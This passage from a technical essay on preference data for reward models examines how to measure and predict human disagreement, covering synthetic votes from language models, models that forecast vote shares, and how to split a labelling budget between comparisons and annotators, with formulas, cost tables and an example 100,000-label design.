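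The model predicted separate clusters of helpfulness scores for 63% of responses that people had given both low and high ratings. It also predicted separate clusters for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, so these clusters are weak evidence that people disagree. The test used ratings of single responses, which don't show how people would vote when comparing two responses.

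### Filling in the missing votes

Another approach is to ask a language model to stand in for the missing annotators. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 70B judge each training comparison ten times, with some randomness in its answers. They converted the votes into a margin:

m = |number of votes for B − 5| / 5

A split of five to five gives a margin of 0, seven to three gives 0.4, and a unanimous vote gives 1. They then trained a reward model on the original human label with the loss

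−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

A larger margin pushes the two rewards further apart, so forecasts are more confident when the synthetic votes agree than when they split.

The margin records how much the synthetic votes agree, but not which response they favour. If all ten votes favour A but the human chose B, the margin is still 1, and training pushes harder towards B. The new loss also isn't a proper scoring rule. When the true vote share is 0.7 and the margin is 0.4, the best-fitting forecast is 0.74.

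Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 comparisons, 25 from each of six datasets. They divided the prompts into those with a single correct answer and those with several acceptable ones.

| Test comparisons | Correlation, ordinary training | Correlation, with margin | Error, ordinary training | Error, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several acceptable answers | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
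| Single correct answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Datasets used in training | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Other datasets | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The gains were largest where ordinary training did worst. However, the target was the average of three annotators' guesses about how ten people would choose, not an actual vote. The results show that synthetic votes can bring a reward model closer to people's impressions of what is controversial, which may differ from how a population would really split.

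Repeated answers from one language model also vary much less than the choices of different people. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested 25 models on 2,262 social dilemmas, each with two possible actions and choices from ten people. They asked every model for advice 20 times per dilemma. When people split about evenly, a model recommended the same action in over 91% of its answers on average. Padmakumar and colleagues' formula would give a margin of about 0.8 for those answers instead of 0.

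Using several models helped only a little. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models, average agreement never fell below 83%. They had told the models to commit to one recommendation, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have predicted the human split if asked.

Random answers can also look like human disagreement. In Bakshi and colleagues' test, four leading models were more certain than the human panel on at least 21 of the 24 pairs of charts, while a calibrated predictor would be more certain on about 11. Only Phi-4, a weaker model, came close to that level. But it misidentified the type of chart, or failed to name one, in 57% of its responses, so its answers probably varied because it couldn't read the charts reliably.

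### Asking a model to predict the split

A language model can state what fraction of people would choose B. Ni and colleagues compared this with sampling ten answers from the model and counting them, using models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. On a random sample of items from five datasets, the stated fraction was closer to the human split than the sampled fraction in 93% of matched tests.

They also compared three ways of answering. Ordinary chat models answered either directly or after writing out some reasoning. Reasoning models, which had additional training on problems with checkable answers, reasoned at length first. The table shows results on HelpSteer2, averaged over five model sizes. The last row shows a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues trained on human vote shares.

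| Model | Error, random sample | Error, divided comparisons | Variance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, direct answer | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Chat model, written reasoning | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning model | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| ModernBERT, trained on vote shares | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Chat models did better on comparisons that divided annotators when they wrote out their reasoning. Across all five datasets, however, reasoning models beat chat models in only 18% of matched tests on such items, and longer reasoning rarely helped them. Ni and colleagues examined 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's prediction relied on everyone applying the annotation guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's prediction took people's different backgrounds into account.

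ModernBERT could have achieved its low error on divided comparisons by always predicting something close to 0.5. Ni and colleagues selected comparisons where the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes, so a constant forecast of 0.5 has an error of at most 0.17 on any of these, and exactly 0.10 on a three-to-two split. ModernBERT's variance correlation of zero suggests that it hadn't learned which comparisons divide people.

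On the random sample, the language models' average error was 0.25, probably no better than that of a constant forecast. In the version of HelpSteer2 used by Halpern and colleagues, the average majority is 74%, so always predicting 0.5 would give an average error of 0.24. The comparison is only approximate because the two samples differ somewhat.

Predictions match human disagreement somewhat better in broader tests on surveys and psychology experiments. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets. A perfect prediction scores 100, and an even split across all the options scores about 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. If 70% of a group chose one of two answers, a prediction of 58% would score about 40. Scores rose steadily with model size, so newer models may do better, but more thinking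 time didn't help.

Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, made models better at following the request to predict a group's answers but also made their predictions less spread out. Overall, the tuned models performed better when people largely agreed and worse when opinions were divided.

Describing a particular group in the prompt may not solve the problem. Models in SimBench predicted the answers of specific demographic groups less accurately than those of broad populations, especially for religious and ideological groups. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested models on choices between cultural norms and personal preferences, with and without the participants' country and demographic details in the prompt. Some models matched the majority's choice but not the percentage of people who made it. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty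 and people's was 0.24.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, provide a less noisy test on chatbot replies, with 25 human labels on each of 500 comparisons. Scores from language models, reward models and automated judges matched average human preferences less closely where annotators disagreed most. Some of this drop is unavoidable because average preferences on divided comparisons are close together, so errors of the same size lower the correlation more.

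### Majority labels and the smoothness assumption

Some of these failures come from replacing several votes with the majority's choice. If 70% of people prefer B on a certain kind of comparison, a majority of five annotators will choose B on 84% of such comparisons, and a majority of 25 on 98%. A model trained with a proper scoring rule will learn those inflated percentages. A single random annotator chooses B on 70% of such comparisons, so one label per comparison gives the model a better target than the majority of 25 votes.

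This explains why models trained on majority labels are overconfident, but not why Zhang and colleagues' Bradley–Terry models failed to detect divided comparisons even when trained on every vote. Having only one label per comparison did not cause that failure either, because training on every vote has the same target as training on one random vote per comparison, with less noise. The models may have lacked the data or features to identify divided comparisons, since they were trained on only about 10,000 comparisons and correctly predicted only about two thirds of individual votes.

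The distributional models show that the text contains some information about disagreement, but it's less clear whether single labels are enough to learn it. Of those models, only the one trained on choices alone could have used ordinary single labels, and it predicted individual votes correctly just 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. The more successful models were trained with both several votes per comparison and more detailed answers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test these separately.

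Pooling requires vote shares to vary smoothly with features that the model can use, and how well this works appears to depend on the task. In Ni and colleagues' tests, small models trained on human votes had variance correlations of 0.43 and 0.55 on hate speech, but close to zero on HelpSteer2. The best language model reached 0.23 on HelpSteer2 without training on votes, so disagreement about chatbot replies is somewhat predictable. A low score doesn't prove that similar comparisons have very different vote shares, since the model may not be using the features that make them similar.

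Pooling looks least reliable across datasets. Padmakumar and colleagues' ordinary reward model had a correlation of 0.73 with estimated vote shares on the datasets it was trained on, but only 0.38 on others. Li and colleagues reported the most encouraging result for single labels, but they used simulated votes on comparisons from the same source as the training data. A comparable human test would train a judge on one human label per comparison and check its forecasts against many human votes on new comparisons.

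## How many comparisons and how many annotators a dataset needs

A developer who can afford a fixed number of labels can spread them over as many comparisons as possible or collect several on each. Spreading them worked better in the earlier examples of training a predictor, but checking a predictor against real disagreement required several labels on the same comparison. The best split depends on what the developer wants to estimate, how much a new comparison costs, and how many people supply the labels.

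Suppose the aim is to estimate the average vote share in a group of similar comparisons. With M comparisons and k labels on each, all from different people, the variance of the estimate is

(V + W/k) / M

V is the variance of p(x) across the group, and W is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)). As explained earlier, k = 1 is best for a fixed number of labels if new comparisons cost nothing. If each new one costs c times as much as a label, the best number of labels per comparison is about

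k = √(cW/V)

If the average vote share is 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, V is 0.04 and W is 0.17. One label per comparison is then best if a new comparison costs less than about half as much as a label. If a new comparison costs four times as much as a label, four labels per comparison are best. A language model can generate pairs of replies almost for free, but prompts from specialists may be expensive.

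### Evidence for spreading labels

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, compared the two strategies on three sets of conversations in which three people had labeled the emotion in each turn. Their model was given some of the labels on one turn and forecast how three annotators would label the next. One strategy spread the available labels evenly over the turns, while the other gave the model all three labels on some turns and none on the rest. Spreading gave better forecasts on all three datasets at each of five budgets, from 0.5 to 2.5 labels per turn on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

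A separate test measured how much each extra label helped predict another annotator's label on the same turn. The table shows the reductions in log loss.

| Dataset | From the first label on a turn | From the second label | From spreading, at one label per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.583 | 0.221 | 0.341 |
| M3ED | 0.578 | 0.184 | 0.248 |
| EmoWOZ | 0.180 | 0.069 | 0.042 |

A second label was worth only 32% to 38% as much as the first. On IEMOCAP, a reduction of 0.341 means the forecasts typically gave the actual labels about 1.4 times as much probability.

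These results concern emotions, not preferences, and the labels were inputs to a model that Wen and colleagues had already trained, so they don't directly show how to divide up training data. Li and colleagues' equal-budget test is closer to that question. In it, one label on each of 50,000 comparisons beat ten labels on each of 5,000, but the labels came from a language model.

An uneven split can do better still if a developer can predict where another label will help. Wen and colleagues trained a simple model to predict this. Allocating labels by its predictions beat an even split at every budget on IEMOCAP and M3ED, but never on EmoWOZ, where it did significantly worse at one label per turn. Simpler rules, such as adding labels where the forecast was least certain, gave mixed results and sometimes made forecasts much worse.

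Spreading ratings over more documents also helps when human ratings are used to rank systems. *Stable ranking probability* measures how reliably repeated studies produce the same ranking. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, with a fixed budget, rating n documents once each gives consistently more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each.

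### What more labels on the same item add

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, kept the items fixed and varied the number of labels on each. The items came from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained a language model on 2,179 items, with 3 to 100 labels on each, and tested it on other items.

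One measure, the KL divergence, showed how far the model's probabilities were from the distribution of human answers. The other, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement, showed whether the model was less certain about items that divide people. The table gives the share of the possible improvement that each number of labels achieved, where 0% is training on the majority's choice and 100% is training on all 100 labels.

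| Labels per item | Total training labels | Match with human answers | Detection of divided items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,537 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 10,895 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 21,790 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 43,580 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 108,950 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 217,900 | 100% | 100% |

Three labels per item gave most of the improvement in matching people's answers, at 3% of the cost of 100 labels. Detecting items that people disagree on took more labels, because a few votes can misrepresent how divided people are. A smaller test on chatbot safety ratings showed the same pattern, where three labels gave 90% of the improvement in matching answers and 62% of the improvement in detecting disagreement.

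Statistical smoothing can replace some of the labels. With ten real labels plus a small imaginary count for each possible answer, Kohli got a KL divergence of 0.137, almost the same as the 0.136 with 100 labels. Smoothing didn't significantly improve the detection of divided items.

The experiment used the same items throughout, so it doesn't show whether 20 labels per item would work better than one label each on 20 times as many items. It also lacked a baseline trained on one random label per item. That would be a fairer comparison than training on the majority's choice, which makes models overconfident.

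In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) studied polarisation, meaning ratings that form separate peaks instead of clustering around one value. They repeatedly sampled annotators from datasets of toxic language and chatbot safety and checked how much their polarisation estimates varied. The estimates became more stable with more annotators, but stability improved little beyond about 20 per item. Only the DICES chatbot safety datasets had enough annotators to test numbers this high, and most of their items showed little polarisation.

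Their measure needs a graded scale because it depends on finding a second peak with a dip before it. A choice between only A and B cannot produce a dip, so the measure would be zero even if people were split equally into two groups with firm, opposite preferences.

Adding labels to a comparison has diminishing returns, partly because the standard error of the vote share shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. On an evenly split comparison, going from 20 labels to 100 reduces the standard error from 0.11 to 0.05. Whether the extra 80 labels are worth buying depends on the precision the developer needs.

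### Why training and evaluation call for different splits

For training, one label per comparison is a good default because it covers the greatest variety of comparisons. A second label may be worthwhile if annotators make many mistakes, as Khetan and colleagues' condition shows. For evaluation, the best split between more comparisons and more annotators per comparison depends on the measure.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to find how many labels it takes to show that one model is better than another. They fitted distributions of human answers to five sets of labels on toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. One simulated model answered exactly as people did, and the other's answers contained extra noise. The researchers varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500.

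On every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to detect the difference with at least one measure, almost always with more than ten labels per item. But the best split between items and annotators varied. Korn and Welty (2026), two members of the team, explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that adding items helps more when the test measures agreement with the majority's choice, while adding annotators helps more when it measures agreement with the full range of opinions.

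The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as there were human labels, so collecting more labels per item reduced the noise in the models' answers as well as in people's. This favoured deeper labeling. A judge that states a probability doesn't have this source of noise.

With a proper scoring rule, one label per comparison is enough to tell which of two such judges is better. If the vote share is 0.7, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 have expected Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.25, as shown earlier. With one label on each of about 84 comparisons, the difference of 0.04 is twice its standard error.

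Measuring how far either judge is from the true vote shares requires the earlier method of multiplying a forecast's errors against two people's labels. With more than two labels per comparison, we can average over all the pairs. For n labels in total and k per comparison, the variance of the estimated squared error is

[kU + 4es² + 2s⁴/(k − 1)] / n

Here e is the average squared error, U is the variance of the squared error across comparisons, and s² is p(x)(1 − p(x)), which we treat as constant. More labels per comparison reduce the last term but increase the first, because they leave fewer comparisons to test. Suppose s² is 0.20 and the judge's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, so e is 0.04 and U is 0.0032. With 10,000 labels, the standard errors are as follows:

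| Labels per comparison | Comparisons | Standard error of the estimated squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | can't be estimated |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.0034 |
| 6 | 1,667 | 0.0026 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.0032 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0059 |

Six labels per comparison work best in this example, and two work nearly as well as 20. Collecting 100 labels per comparison works much worse, because the developer then tests only 100 comparisons and the result depends too heavily on which ones.

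### Labels from the same people

These calculations treat every label as independent, but most annotators label many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier kind of simulation by resampling real annotators together with their labels. In one dataset, the same people rated all 20 social media comments in a batch. The table shows the smallest number of labels that detected a difference between two models, one of which had 30% of its answers changed at random.

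| Measure | Ignoring shared annotators | Accounting for them | Best number of labels per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| F1 score | 500 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average distance from vote shares | 500 | 1,000 | 20 |

The last column applies when the test accounts for shared annotators. Ignoring shared annotators made the data seem two to five times as informative as they were. The best numbers of labels per comment fit the rule that more items help most when measuring majority agreement, while more people per item help most when measuring vote shares. The rule doesn't always hold, since on one of the DICES datasets even majority agreement worked best with 40 labels per conversation. Real models may differ by much less than these simulated ones, which would increase the number of labels needed.

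Collecting more labels from the same annotators improves precision only up to a limit, which depends on the number of annotators. If H people each supply the same number of labels on one kind of comparison, the standard error of the average vote share can't fall below √(v/H), where v is the variance between people. The table shows this limit for comparisons between a brief and a detailed reply when 70% of choices favor the brief one. Moderate differences between people correspond to the earlier beta distribution (v = 0.019), and two firm camps correspond to v = 0.21.

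| Annotators | Dataset of about this size | Limit, moderate differences | Limit, two firm camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | InstructGPT | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| 599 | PrivacyAlign | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| 1,500 | PRISM | 0.004 | 0.012 |

With 40 annotators in two camps, a 95% interval would extend about 14 percentage points on either side of the estimate, even after a million labels. This assumes the annotators are a random sample of the target population.

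Uneven workloads make the limit worse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 annotators supply half the labels. The average then depends so heavily on those 20 that it is only as precise as an average over 78 people who contribute equally. A developer can avoid this by capping the number of labels per person or by giving each person equal weight in the analysis.

### What existing datasets collect

Preference datasets differ widely in how many labels they have per comparison and in what they record about annotators.

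| Dataset | Labels per comparison | Annotators and individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF) | 1 | No demographic details or identifiers in the public files |
| PRISM | 1 | Over 1,500 people, with identifiers and demographic details |
| Community Alignment | 1 for most, more for some | People in five countries, with linked labels |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | Individual ratings, published after the combined ones |
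| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 collected, 3 kept | The three judgements that agree most |
| MultiPref | 4 | Linked labels |
| PrivacyAlign | 2 to 6 | 599 people, with written reasons for their choices |

HH-RLHF supports only pooling across comparisons. PRISM also supports models of individual tastes, but it can't show directly how people split on a conversation because only one person judged each one. MultiPref allows both kinds of analysis. Persistent disagreement is the hardest of the three targets to study with existing data because repeat labels are scarce.

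Imai and colleagues found that the strength of preferences varied less in HH-RLHF than in PRISM or Community Alignment. This may be because HH-RLHF had a smaller pool of annotators or because it focused more narrowly on two qualities, but we can't tell which from the labels.

The number of labels per comparison can also be misleading if a developer has selected which labels to keep. When annotators choose only between A and B, at least three of any five labels match, so keeping the three that agree most would make every comparison with five labels look unanimous. HelpSteer3-Preference uses a graded scale, so the effect is less extreme, but the remaining labels still understate disagreement.

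*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,350 comparisons between AI agent actions that might reveal private information. The researchers collected at least two labels for each training comparison and three for each test comparison, and added more when annotators disagreed without a clear majority. This is a sensible way to find a majority, but it can distort vote shares. If the true share preferring B is 0.7, and a third person labels the comparison only when the first two disagree, the average fraction of B labels is 0.73. Using only the first two labels avoids this bias.

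Two annotators agreed on 78% of PrivacyAlign's comparisons, but Tamber and colleagues kept only pairs for which at least two of three language models preferred the same response. The rate might have been lower without this filter. Annotators could also revise their choices after reading an AI-generated summary of the differences between the responses, so their final labels may not be fully independent.

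### How many labels each target takes

To estimate a vote share to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.1²

labels from different people. The number is highest when people are evenly split.

| True vote share | Labels for a margin of 0.1 | Labels for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 384 |
| 0.7 | 81 | 323 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 138 |

Doing this for 50,000 evenly split comparisons would take 4.8 million labels for the wider margin and 19 million for the narrower one. If a group of comparisons has similar vote shares, pooling them can achieve the wider margin with 96 labels for the whole group.

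Persistent disagreement is much more expensive to measure on individual comparisons. Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many labels would be enough to decide whether to average people's choices, personalise or ask further questions. Their rule compares persistent disagreement and the share of people with no preference with two thresholds. For Q comparisons and a probability δ of any wrong decision, the required number of repeat pairs per comparison is

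(32/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ)

The margin Γ is the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold. With 1,000 comparisons, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, each comparison needs about 37,400 repeat pairs, 149,700 single labels and 2,340 labels with an option to abstain. That is about 227 million labels in total, counting each repeat pair as two. The margin is measured on the paper's scale, where persistent disagreement is four times v, so it corresponds to a difference of only 0.025 in v.

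These numbers guarantee the result, but smaller ones may be enough. A normal approximation suggests that about 1,650 repeat pairs per comparison would measure persistent disagreement this precisely when vote shares are even. That would still take 3.3 million labels for 1,000 comparisons, so in practice developers have to estimate persistent disagreement as an average over many comparisons or predict it with a model.

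How well we can estimate the taste distribution depends on the number of annotators as well as the number of labels from each. Ten yes-or-no tastes can occur in 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 annotators are too few to estimate how common each combination is. But ten tastes form only 45 pairs, and if we knew each annotator's tastes exactly, 1,000 annotators would be enough to estimate the correlation between any two tastes with a standard error of about 0.03.

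### A design with 100,000 labels

A single dataset can serve all three targets if different parts of it are used for different questions. Suppose a developer recruits 1,000 people at random from the target population and assigns comparisons to them at random, with the two responses in random order. Each person labels 80 comparisons that nobody else sees at first. Then 5,000 of these comparisons each get a label from a second person, and the original annotators judge a different 5,000 again after a delay. In addition, 100 of the 1,000 people judge the same 100 new comparisons.

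The costs below assume that a label takes two minutes and that annotators earn $15 an hour, so each label costs 50 cents. These rates are illustrative and exclude platform fees and the cost of bringing people back for repeat labels. Asking for written explanations, as PrivacyAlign does, would raise the cost considerably.

| Part | Labels | Cost | What it estimates | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
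| 80,000 comparisons, one label each | 80,000 | $40,000 | Average vote share of 800 similar comparisons | about 0.02 |
| Second annotator on 5,000 | 5,000 | $2,500 | Average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) | 0.0035 |
| Repeat labels on another 5,000 | 5,000 | $2,500 | Average persistent disagreement, using both sets of extra labels | 0.005 |
| 100 comparisons, 100 people each | 10,000 | $5,000 | Each comparison's vote share | up to 0.05 |

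The developer trains the predictor on the 80,000 single labels and can use their annotator identifiers to model individual tastes. If each person chooses between a brief and a detailed reply eight times, and the variance between people is 0.019, the developer can estimate that variance with a standard error of about 0.002.

Correlations between tastes are harder to estimate from so few labels. With eight labels on each of two tastes that vary this much, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.22, because chance variation in the labels makes each person's measured tastes imprecise. A hierarchical model can correct for this, but the standard error of the correlation would rise from 0.03 to about 0.07.

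The developer can test the predictor on the comparisons that have a second annotator. For the judge in the earlier example, this would measure an average squared error of 0.04 to within about 0.007 with 95% confidence. The developer has to leave these comparisons out of training, or train several versions of the predictor and test each one on comparisons not used to train it.

Together with the repeat labels, they also give the average persistent disagreement. With the earlier disagreement rates (40% between two people and 25% for one person answering twice), the estimate is 0.075, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.066 to 0.084, assuming that people judge each comparison afresh. That is precise enough for an overall figure, but if the developer divides the comparisons into 20 equal categories, the standard error in each is about 0.02, so only large differences between categories would be visible.

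To estimate what share of people have no preference, the developer could replace 2,000 of the single labels with ones where annotators can abstain. If 18% of people abstained, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points.

The 100 shared comparisons measure individual vote shares to within about 0.1, so they can reveal comparisons on which the predictor is badly wrong. The 5,000 comparisons with two labels each measure the predictor's average error more precisely and use half as many extra labels.

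Having the same 100 people judge all of these comparisons also shows which choices tend to occur together. The correlation between people's choices on any two comparisons has a standard error of about 0.1. But the errors in the vote shares are also correlated. If too many of the 100 people happen to like brief replies, the vote share for every brief reply will be too high. Using different people for each comparison would reduce this problem but remove most of the information about which choices occur together.

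The three additional parts take up a fifth of the budget. Spending everything on single labels would give the developer 25% more labels and reduce the standard error of a group's average by about 11%. A flexible predictor might gain less, because at the convergence rate given earlier for ten features, 25% more labels reduce the error by about 2%.

A developer can also collect the shared comparisons first and use them to plan the rest. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, did something similar when asking people whether interviewers had paraphrased their guests. They collected about 20 labels on each of 100 exchanges, used the results to decide how to allocate annotators, and then averaged six to eight labels on each of 500 more. For preferences, 100 well-measured vote shares would give rough values of V and W. The developer could put these and the actual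 cost of a new comparison into the formula for k before buying the other 90,000 labels.
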